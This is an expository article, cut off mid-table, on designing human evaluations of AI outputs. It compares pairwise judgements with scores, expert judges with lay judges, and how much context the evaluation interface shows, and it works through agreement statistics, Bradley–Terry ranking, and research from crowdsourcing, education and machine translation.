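# Pairwise comparison, expert judgement and interface context in the human evaluation of AI outputs

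## Who judges, how they answer and what they see

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI model has produced, such as an answer, a translation, a legal memo or a program. Researchers use it to assess qualities that have no answer key, such as the clarity of an explanation or the persuasiveness of a brief.

The most visible use of pairwise comparison is to rank models. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the leaderboard, which the site computes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning the results of paired contests into ratings.

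Developers also train models on human judgements. People choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of this kind with 40,476 samples, each judged by three to five people. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

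A newer use of human judgements is to check LLM judges, which are large language models that evaluate outputs in place of people. An LLM judge costs far less than a person, but its verdicts may not match those of people. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *GDPval*, which introduces a test built from the real work of 44 occupations. Their automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The first figure should be compared with the second, because a grader can hardly be expected to match experts more closely than they match each other.

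### Three design choices

Suppose a person tells a chatbot about taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and a few messages later asks what to take for a headache. Two models give answers that differ in a single word. Answer A recommends paracetamol, and answer B recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. Anyone who wants people to judge these two answers has to decide who the judges will be, how they will respond and what they will see.

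Evaluators can be experts, who have professional or research knowledge of the output's subject, or non-experts, such as crowd workers hired online or ordinary users. A pharmacist comparing two replies would probably question a mention of ibuprofen, while a non-expert might find both replies equally sensible. Expertise depends on the output (the pharmacist is a non-expert on indemnification clauses), and studies differ in how much they require. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, and their experts averaged 14. For HelpSteer3, annotators qualified with a relevant degree for science questions and with work experience in software engineering for code.

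In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees A and B together and says which is better. The answer can be a simple vote or a graded one. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from A being "much better" to B being "much better", plus an option to reject both. The question can also be narrower than overall quality. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Google researchers testing their medical model Med-PaLM 2 asked which of two answers was more likely to cause harm and which could cause the more severe harm. In the warfarin case, these questions point the evaluator to the problem much more directly than "which do you prefer?" does.

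In an absolute rating, the evaluator scores one output on a scale, say from 0 to 100, and may never see the other. A rubric splits the score into criteria written in advance, each with points, such as two points for asking about other medicines or minus ten for recommending a drug that interacts with warfarin. In error marking, the evaluator highlights errors in the text and labels them by type and severity, for example marking "ibuprofen" as a major factual error, and a formula turns all the marks into a score. Other variants include best-worst scaling, in which the evaluator picks the best and the worst of a small set. The formats also differ in how many judgements they need. Popp, Keck and colleagues evaluated eight texts in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* Rating them required eight judgements per quality criterion, whereas comparing every text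 with every other required 28.

Interface context is everything the evaluation screen shows besides the output. In the warfarin case, if the screen shows only the last message, both pieces of headache advice look ordinary even to the pharmacist, because the fact that makes one dangerous is missing. If it shows the whole conversation, the pharmacist has enough information, but a lay evaluator might still need a list of drug interactions. Studies vary widely in what they give evaluators. Popp and colleagues put a box on every page with the source text and the question the models had answered. Patwardhan and colleagues gave their experts the full request and its reference files, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. The HelpSteer3 annotators could search the web but were not allowed to use language models.

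### Experts can compare, and non-experts can rate

The choice of evaluator is independent of the choice of answer format, so experts can make pairwise comparisons. People who plan an evaluation sometimes treat experts and pairwise comparison as alternatives. This mistake is easy to make because the best-known comparison site polls the general public, while much expert review uses rubrics or error marks.

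Some studies use experts for both pairwise comparison and scoring. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 pairwise preferences and 1,539 rubric scores from one pool of practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, physicians both compared pairs of answers and rated single answers, and lay people also rated single answers.

Machine translation illustrates the problem with changing the raters and the answer format together. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes data from the field's annual shared tasks in which mostly non-expert raters gave scores from 0 to 100, while professional translators marked errors. If the two sets of ratings disagree about a system, it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether the raters or the format caused the difference. A later scheme, in which experts mark errors and then also give a score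 from 0 to 100, reduces this problem slightly.

Medical studies often ask non-experts to rate answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay participants single answers to real patients' questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model the rest, and four physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants scored the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. This is close to the warfarin case, but not every low-accuracy answer was dangerous, since the label included answers that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes". Participants also never saw a good and a bad answer side by side, so the study doesn't show how well lay people would have compared them.

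The grid below places these practices by evaluator and format.

| | Compare outputs | Score one output at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-experts** | Arena votes; the general-topic part of the data from Wang and colleagues | 0–100 ratings of translations; lay ratings of medical answers in Shekar and colleagues |
| **Experts** | Occupational experts in Patwardhan and colleagues; lawyers' preferences in Yang and colleagues; physicians comparing Med-PaLM 2 answers | Translators' error marks; lawyers' rubric scores in Yang and colleagues; physicians rating Med-PaLM 2 answers |

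Interface context adds a third dimension, since any combination of judge and answer format can be used with a screen that shows little context or a lot. Judges can also bring context of their own. An Arena voter has usually written the request and so knows the situation behind it, unlike a hired annotator reading the same request.

### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

Reliability is the extent to which other evaluators, or the same evaluators on another occasion, would reach the same judgement. Validity is the extent to which a judgement reflects the quality it is meant to measure. If ten lay evaluators all prefer answer B because ibuprofen is the painkiller they take at home, their judgements are reliable but not a valid measure of medical safety. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that oversimplified or biased guidelines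 can produce high agreement, and that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material. Yang and colleagues add that evaluators may converge on surface cues only loosely related to quality. Most studies nonetheless report agreement, because measuring it requires only a second evaluator, while measuring validity requires independent evidence of quality.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Its weakness is that people agree by luck, and they do so often when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 medical answers as safe or dangerous:

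| | Ben: safe | Ben: dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Ana: dangerous** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each evaluator kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels at random. Both would then say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and "dangerous" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the two labels had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The lower figure is less misleading here, because the evaluators agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least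 one of them called dangerous. Anyone running a medical chatbot would care about those answers.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For Ana and Ben, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works for any number of evaluators, can be used when some judgements are missing, and lets the researcher define how far apart two verdicts are. For example, if the researcher squares the difference between scores on a scale from 0 to 100, scores of 80 and 82 count as a disagreement of 4, and scores of 80 and 20 as one of 3,600.

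Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the field has never agreed on the thresholds. It is more useful to know how a kappa was obtained. In a two-way choice with both options equally common, the 71% agreement among the GDPval experts would give a kappa of about 0.42, though this is only a rough figure because those experts could also call a tie. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3, using a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before computing it, they kept only the three closest judgements on each sample and dropped the samples where even those three differed widely, so agreement across the original judgements was almost certainly lower.

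### Single outputs and whole systems

An item-level judgement concerns one output or one pair of outputs, while a system-level judgement pools many of these to assess a whole model. A judge can agree poorly with human votes at the item level and still rank systems much as people do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems. Users had already voted on each comparison. Every judge matched the votes poorly at the item level, with a median kappa of 0.22, but agreement at the system level varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27, and its ranking put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the users' ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05, and its ranking matched the users' on 21 pairs, compared with an average of 18 for a random ordering.

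Pooling many weak verdicts can yield a good ranking. If each verdict favours the better system 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 100 verdicts will favour it about 97% of the time. Collecting more verdicts does not cancel errors that lean the same way. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems in which users clearly preferred one. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku reliably favoured the system users preferred in 22 of them. Luna failed to do so in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts. Some of the disagreement behind the low kappas is surely noise from the voter, since the reference is a single vote from a single user.

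Which level matters depends on the use. A leaderboard can be reliable overall with noisy verdicts, as long as they are not biased, but ordering the top systems is harder. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, cites a warning that a good overall rank correlation is little evidence that the best few are in the right order. A clinic that wants to know whether answer B is safe needs that one verdict to be right. Pooling verdicts can even hide a safety problem, because recommending a dangerous drug once in a thousand answers barely lowers a system's win rate.

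Disagreements about how to design evaluations tend to be about who judges, how they answer and what they see. One view is that people judge more dependably when they choose between two outputs than when they score one. Another is that evaluators must know the subject, because non-experts will miss the errors that matter most. A third is that non-experts can judge well if the screen shows them the information they lack.

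## The case for comparison

People who score outputs differ in how generous they are. One evaluator saves scores above 90 for flawless work while another gives 90 to anything competent, so a researcher who sees a 75 can't tell which kind of evaluator gave it. The main argument for pairwise comparison is that this generosity doesn't matter when evaluators only have to say which of two outputs is better.

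### How severity cancels

Suppose evaluator j scores output i, and the score has three parts:

r_ij = q_i + s_j + e_ij

Here q_i is the quality of the output and s_j is the evaluator's severity, which is negative for a strict evaluator and positive for a lenient one. The last term, e_ij, is noise: anything that would come out differently if the same person judged the same output again. Say output A deserves 70 and output B deserves 60. Carla is lenient and adds 10 points to everything, while Dev is strict and takes off 10. Without noise, they would give these scores:

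| | Output A (quality 70) | Output B (quality 60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Carla (+10)** | 80 | 70 |
| **Dev (−10)** | 60 | 50 |

Suppose output A deserves 70 and output B deserves 60, but Carla scores everything 10 points too high and Dev scores everything 10 points too low. If Dev scores only A and Carla scores only B, A gets 60 and B gets 70, so the worse output ranks higher. If each of them compares both outputs, Carla weighs 80 against 70 and Dev weighs 60 against 50. Both find A better by 10 points, because each rater's bias shifts both scores equally.

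Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* that the same reasoning applies to yes-or-no labels. People need a personal threshold to decide whether a comment is toxic, and thresholds vary from person to person, but they don't need one to decide which of two comments is more toxic.

But severity also cancels out when one evaluator scores both outputs. Carla's two scores differ by 10, and so do Dev's. Part of the advantage of comparison therefore comes from having the same person judge both outputs, and researchers can get that part by having each person score both and subtracting. Suppose A is 10 points better than B, and severity and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If different people score A and B, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 20,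 and A gets the higher score 69% of the time. If one person scores both, the standard deviation falls to about 14, and A gets the higher score 76% of the time. A comparison with the same amount of noise would also be right 76% of the time. A study that tests comparisons against scores from separate people will therefore make comparison look better largely because one person judges both outputs.

Comparison may still have advantages over scoring. An evaluator's severity can drift, so Dev may be harsher when scoring A on Monday than when scoring B on Friday. Seeing two outputs together also makes their differences visible, which matters a lot when they differ in one word, like the two answers about headache pills. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite psychological research that supports this, including an argument that judgements of single items are worse because they lack a clear anchor. If that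 is right, comparison reduces the noise term as well as the severity term. Scoring can provide some of this benefit too when it uses side-by-side error marking, in which the evaluator sees two translations together but still marks each one.

Personal taste, such as Dev's liking for bullet points, doesn't cancel in either format, because it favours some outputs over others. Nor does a bias that most evaluators share, such as one towards longer answers. Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated shared bias with 100 artificial evaluators, who labelled 512 items either by a majority of three yes-or-no votes or by pairwise comparisons. When the evaluators were biased against items with an irrelevant feature, such as the race of the person in a profile photo, the comparisons reproduced the bias, but less than the votes did. Comparison also did better the more the evaluators' thresholds varied, but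 this follows almost directly from the set-up, since the artificial evaluators used their thresholds only when voting.

### From wins to scores

A list of verdicts such as "A beat B" is not yet a ranking. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to get from one to the other, which he called the law of comparative judgement. In its simplest version, the evaluator perceives each output's quality with some random error, drawn from a normal distribution, and picks whichever output seems better at that moment. The probability that A wins is then

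P(A beats B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the perceived difference, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Two equally good outputs each win half the time. If A is better by one σ, it wins 84% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its leaderboard, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B)) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

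The second form uses a "strength" p = e^q for each output, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose evaluators have judged three outputs as follows:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | A wins 30, B wins 20 |
| B and C | 100 | B wins 80, C wins 20 |
| A and C | 0 | – |

Ranking by win rate puts B first, because B won 100 of its 150 comparisons (67%) and A won 30 of 50 (60%). But most of B's wins were against C, and B lost to A. If C's strength is set to 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, B's strength is 4, because B beat C by 80 to 20. A's strength is 1.5 times B's, or 6, because A beat B by 30 to 20. The model therefore ranks them A, B, C. It also predicts that A would beat C, a pair nobody judged, with probability 6/7, or 86%. Thurstone's model gives 86% too, and in practice the two models rarely differ by enough to matter.

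Real data don't fit this neatly when evaluators have judged every pair, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. For Bradley–Terry, these are the strengths at which each output's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Fitting often makes little difference when all outputs face similar opponents. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores gave less reliable and less valid results than fitted ones in only about a fifth of cases.

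Both formulas depend only on the difference between two qualities, so an evaluator's severity does not enter them. For the same reason, the scores have no natural zero, and adding 5 to every q leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Experiments with crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people judge with less noise when they compare than when they score. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them to a scoring version or a comparison version. In one task, workers either estimated what fraction of a box a circle filled or picked which of two circles filled more of its box.

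To compare the formats fairly, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. A worker who put one circle at 30% and the next at 40% had in effect chosen the second, and a tie counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines for a product and rating image results for the search "Internet", had none, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with each other. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures:

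| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
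| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparison gave fewer errors than scoring on six of the seven tasks, but the gaps are mostly smaller than in the 2014 version of the paper. That version reported a 46% error for scored city distances, against 20% here, and had comparison slightly ahead on taglines. The gains are clearest for circles and piano notes, which test perception. The tasks most like judging a chatbot's answer are the search results and the taglines, which workers rated for originality, clarity and relevance. Comparison was two points worse on taglines and four points better on search results, and differences that small could easily be chance.

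The times are probably less impressive than they look. They cover the whole task, and workers in the comparison version probably gave fewer answers because it grouped the same questions into pairs. Making one comparison may well have taken at least as long as giving one score.

The researchers also pooled the judgements by repeatedly drawing five workers from each version. They fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and a simple averaging model to the scores, then checked both sets of estimates against the truth. For city distances, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores (0.168 against 0.330), and for piano notes they had somewhat less (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, the errors were practically the same. Comparisons gave a better rank order on all three tasks. For distances,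 Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with scores.

Shah and colleagues then asked how much less noisy comparisons must be to come out ahead. Suppose evaluators make n judgements spread evenly over d outputs. Averaging the scores gives a mean squared error per output of

σ_c² × d/n

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. Under Thurstone's model, comparisons give

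b × σ² × d/n

where σ is the noise in one comparison and b depends on how far apart the outputs are relative to that noise. Both errors shrink with d/n, so the choice of format doesn't depend on how many outputs or judgements there are. Comparison is better if b × σ² is less than σ_c².

Shah and colleagues could only place b between two loose bounds. With the constants in the 2014 paper, the upper bound is never below 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparison does better only if its noise variance is less than an eightieth of that of the scores. The real threshold is much easier to meet, at least for close outputs. Their practical advice, which is more reliable than the constants, is to collect a small sample in both formats on items with known answers, measure the noise, and then choose.

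### Comparative judgement in education

Schools and exam boards have tested comparison on a much larger scale than AI researchers had until recently. Education researchers call the method comparative judgement and apply it to students' work. Alastair Pollitt wrote or co-wrote much of the early advocacy for it. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and obtained a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. One reason they gave for using the method was that individual judges' biases cancel out.

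The 0.97 may be inflated because the method was "adaptive". Software used the results so far to choose which essays to pair next. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other highly rated essays, and the early luck can stay in its score. This can spread the scores further apart than real differences in quality would, which can raise the usual reliability statistic. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) examined this problem after simulations had cast doubt on such high figures.

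Researchers measure reliability in two main ways. Scale separation reliability estimates the share of variation in the final scores that reflects real differences rather than estimation error. Split-halves reliability is more direct. Researchers divide the judges at random into two groups, build a scale from each group's decisions, and correlate the two scales. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They found that scale separation reliability can serve as a proxy for agreement between judges, but recommended a threshold of 0.8 rather than the 0.7 researchers had accepted. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments gave higher figures: 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

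Each comparison involves two items, so comparing each of 100 essays ten times takes 500 decisions. But these figures may not apply to AI outputs. According to *Comparative judgement in education research*, the method is more reliable when the items vary more in quality. Essays from a whole year group range from very poor to excellent, whereas answers from two leading models are often almost equally good, so evaluators will need many more comparisons to separate them.

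*Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2014) tested how much the judges' knowledge matters. First-year mathematics students wrote a one-page answer about the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function. Three groups then compared the answers in pairs, without marking criteria, and chose the one with the better "conceptual understanding". The groups were 193 of the students, mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, and nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. The analysis covered 168 answers.

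Jones and Alcock split the experts into two halves, whose scales correlated at 0.86. The same split among the students gave a correlation of 0.72. The students' scale correlated with the experts' at 0.77, a good result for people who had only just encountered the material. The novices' scale correlated with the experts' at 0.64, far higher than the researchers had expected from people who couldn't follow the mathematics.

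The novices seem to have judged by appearance. In interviews they justified their choices by presentation alone, and the computer file size of an answer, a crude measure of its length, correlated at 0.45 with both their scores and the experts'. Good answers tended to be longer and better laid out, so a judge who looked only at length and layout could do fairly well. The novices also had the highest scale separation reliability of any group (0.97, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the two halves of the experts), so they were judging something other than mathematics very consistently. Comparison had removed the differences in how severely they judged, but it did not make up for their lack of knowledge.

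One student saw the same danger among the peers. At least half of the answers this student read said that the function was continuous everywhere, which was wrong, and their authors would presumably mark a correct answer down. (Students who happened to meet their own work in a pair, which occurred 29 times, chose it every time. The researchers removed those judgements.)

The study shows that people comparing answers without a rubric can agree well on a quality as vague as conceptual understanding. This is useful for judging AI outputs, where it is often hard to write down in advance what makes an answer good. The study can't show that comparison works better than marking, because nobody in it scored the answers one at a time.

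### Does a comparison waste information?

One objection to comparisons is that they carry less information than scores. A score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, while a comparison without ties can take only two, and so carries at most one bit. Two scores can also be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, but a comparison can't be turned back into two scores. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing data can't add information to it. It therefore seems that comparisons could never be the better data.

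Shah and colleagues reply that the argument assumes people compare items by scoring each one in their heads and then subtracting. If they did, comparisons derived from scores would contain as many errors as direct ones, but on most of the tasks they contained more. A direct comparison is therefore a separate measurement with its own noise. One comparison doesn't show how large the gap between two outputs is, but many comparisons do, because an output that wins 90% of the time is further ahead than one that wins 60%. This fails only when one output always wins, because the data then put no upper limit on the gap.

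The loss remains, and it can be calculated for close outputs. If people perceive each output with the same noise whether they score or compare, then under Thurstone's model b is about 0.79 and σ² is twice the noise variance of a single score. Comparisons then have about 1.57 times the squared error of the same number of scores, so an evaluator would need about 57% more comparisons than scores for the same accuracy, and each comparison involves reading two outputs. Differences in severity can easily reverse this. If severity varies as much as noise, as in the example of Carla and Dev, and a different person gives each score, the variance of the scores doubles and comparisons are again more accurate. The case for comparison is therefore strongest when evaluators differ a lot in severity and each sees only a few outputs.

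Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, challenge the argument by proving that scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even when nothing is known about how evaluators use the scale. Many researchers believe that only the order is useful in this case. The proof allows each evaluator to use any scale, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as that evaluator gives better outputs higher scores.

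In their simplest case there are two outputs and two evaluators, and each evaluator scores one output, assigned at random. No evaluator has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to flip a coin. Choosing the output with the higher score sounds better, but if one evaluator is always more generous, it just picks whichever output that evaluator received and is right half the time. Wang and Shah's rule is to choose the higher-scored output with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

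P(choose the higher-scored output) = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

where w is an increasing function such as w(x) = x/(1 + x).

In their example, output 2 is better. Evaluator 1 would give the outputs 1 and 5, and evaluator 2 would give them 6 and 8. There are two possible assignments:

| Assignment | Score of output 1 | Score of output 2 | Gap | Chance of choosing output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 gets output 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 94% |
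| Evaluator 2 gets output 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 25% |

The average is 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The rule works because the gap widens when the more generous evaluator scores the better output, and narrows or reverses when that evaluator scores the worse one. A large gap is therefore slightly better evidence than a small one, whatever scales the evaluators use. Wang and Shah extend the proof to rankings of many items, using scores to order the pairs that the rankings leave undecided.

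The proof doesn't contradict the crowd-work experiments. It assumes that an evaluator's scores agree with the ranking the same evaluator would give, and Wang and Shah say that this may fail in quick crowd tasks. They had careful work such as reviewing conference papers in mind. The guaranteed advantage can also be very small, and the rule loses accuracy when evaluators are well calibrated. Their result does rule out discarding scores just because evaluators use the scale differently. A careful evaluator who has read two outputs can easily give both a preference and two scores.

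### Too many pairs

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs. Going from 100 outputs to 1,000 increases the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500, while the number of scores needed grows only tenfold.

Evaluators don't have to judge every pair, as the example with A, B and C showed. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of randomly chosen comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 100 to 1,000 outputs then takes about 15 times as many comparisons, while judging every pair would take roughly 100 times as many. They saw this growth in their simulation and in real data, for which crowd workers had judged which conversation contained more disagreement in all 820 pairs of 41 Twitter conversations.

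The accuracy of a ranking also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues proved that comparing every output with one common reference can be about as efficient as spreading the same number of comparisons over all pairs. A chain, in which each output is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse because errors build up along it. A design with two large groups linked by a single pair is also much worse. When they tried five designs with crowd workers, the chain did worst and the full set of pairs did best. A developer who tests each new model only against the previous one is building a chain. Testing every model against a common reference avoids the build-up of errors, provided the reference is not so weak or so strong that almost every comparison goes the same way.

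### Preferences that go in circles

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both place all outputs on a single line. People's preferences may not fit on one. Suppose three evaluators rank three answers, and care respectively about accuracy, clarity and brevity:

| Evaluator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | A | B | C |
| **Clarity** | B | C | A |
| **Brevity** | C | A | B |

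Suppose answer A beats answer B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each answer has won half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair actually split two to one.

Scoring doesn't solve this. If the evaluators had given 3 points to their favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, each answer would have received 6 points, and the totals would not have shown that the evaluators wanted different things. With comparisons, a researcher can at least look for circles and check whether the model's predictions match the votes. Some circles are noise. If three outputs are equally good and one random verdict decides each pair, a circle appears a quarter of the time. When a circle persists over many votes, "better" probably means several things at once, and the researcher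 will learn more by asking about accuracy and clarity separately than by collecting more votes.

### The winner may still be bad

The hardest objection for comparison to answer is that it doesn't show whether any of the answers is acceptable. If two chatbots both recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, one of them will still win, perhaps for its friendlier tone. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, more comparisons between such answers won't reveal that all of them are dangerous.

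Narimanzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulation by labelling an item toxic if its score was above the average for all items, and using artificial data in which the true boundary was exactly at that average. On a real website where 2% of comments are toxic, the same rule would label roughly half of all comments toxic.

One remedy is to let evaluators reject both outputs, as the HelpSteer3 annotators could. Another is to add reference outputs of known quality to the pool. If a pharmacist has judged one answer barely acceptable, any answer that reliably loses to it is unacceptable, so the reference serves as a pass mark. Both remedies bring back an absolute judgement and the question of how strict it should be. With a reference, someone who knows the subject makes that judgement only once, and evaluators can then go on comparing. But they still have to recognise that an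 answer is worse than the reference, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the drug interaction won't.

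## The case for expert judges

The main argument for expert judges is that people can't report an error they don't recognise, whatever format they answer in. Someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin can vote between the two headache answers, score each from 0 to 100 or highlight errors in them, but in every format "ibuprofen" will look as ordinary to them as "paracetamol".

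The data processing inequality, which seemed to count against comparisons, makes this argument precise. Let E be whether an answer contains a dangerous error, Z the impression an evaluator forms of the answer, and R the evaluator's response. The response depends on the answer only through the impression, so

I(E; R) ≤ I(E; Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If dangerous answers make the same impression as safe ones, the right-hand side is zero. The response then reveals nothing about the danger, whether it is a vote, a score or a set of error marks.

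Asking more people helps only under certain conditions. Suppose that a share d of evaluators know about the drug interaction and always choose the safe answer, while everyone else chooses it with probability g. The safe answer's expected share of the vote is

d + (1 − d) × g

If the people who don't know choose at random (g = 0.5), the safe answer gets more than half the vote as soon as anyone knows, and the majority of a large enough crowd will choose it. But if they lean towards ibuprofen because they take it at home, and choose the safe answer 40% of the time, more than one evaluator in six has to know for the safe answer to get a majority. If one in ten knows, the safe answer gets 46%, and adding voters makes the wrong result more certain.

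None of this establishes how many errors take expertise to notice. Lay people can notice bad grammar, contradictions and ignored instructions as well as experts can. The case for experts therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that other people miss the errors that matter.

### What experts look for

A pharmacist may also notice that an answer leaves out a question about what other medicines the person takes. Omissions like this are especially hard for lay evaluators to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and they would need to know what a good answer would have contained.

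Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied this knowledge by asking people to write evaluation criteria. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's help. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three answers to each request and revised the criteria. The table gives the average number of criteria on some of the nutrition topics, before and after participants saw the answers:

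| Topic of the criterion | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay people, before | Lay people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correct allergens | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Being understandable | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

No lay person wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet. The dietitians wrote such criteria before seeing any answers, and one added a ban on two more diets after an answer recommended them. In mathematics, only the teachers wrote criteria about correct concepts and terminology. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts care about an answer's content and lay people about its presentation. The last row of the table complicates this conclusion, because after seeing answers the dietitians wrote more criteria about clarity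 than the lay people did.

With five people in each group, the exact averages mean little, and nobody tested whether the experts' criteria led to better verdicts. But none of the lay criteria covered safety, so a rubric built only from users' wishes may leave it out. Non-experts can apply some of the criteria that experts write. One dietitian, for example, asked for cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar, which anyone can check on the packet. But an expert still has to apply a criterion such as "gives safe advice for Crohn's disease".

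### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation provides the most detailed comparison of experts and non-experts, because both groups have judged the same outputs on the same scale. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated news translations from the field's 2020 shared task, using 1,418 segments (mostly single sentences) translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, including three by people for German and two for English. The systems are now old, but the study's design is still instructive.

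Professional translators, who could see the original text, marked errors with a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Its main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may mislead the reader or sits in a prominent place, a minor one is noticeable but not misleading, and a neutral mark records a personal preference. The weights are:

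| Type of error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

Translators mark at most five errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

Suppose a Chinese sentence says that a ministry announced on Tuesday that a new bridge will not open before June, and a system translates it as "Ministry said on Tuesday, that the new bridge will open before June." A translator might mark three errors:

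| Error | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
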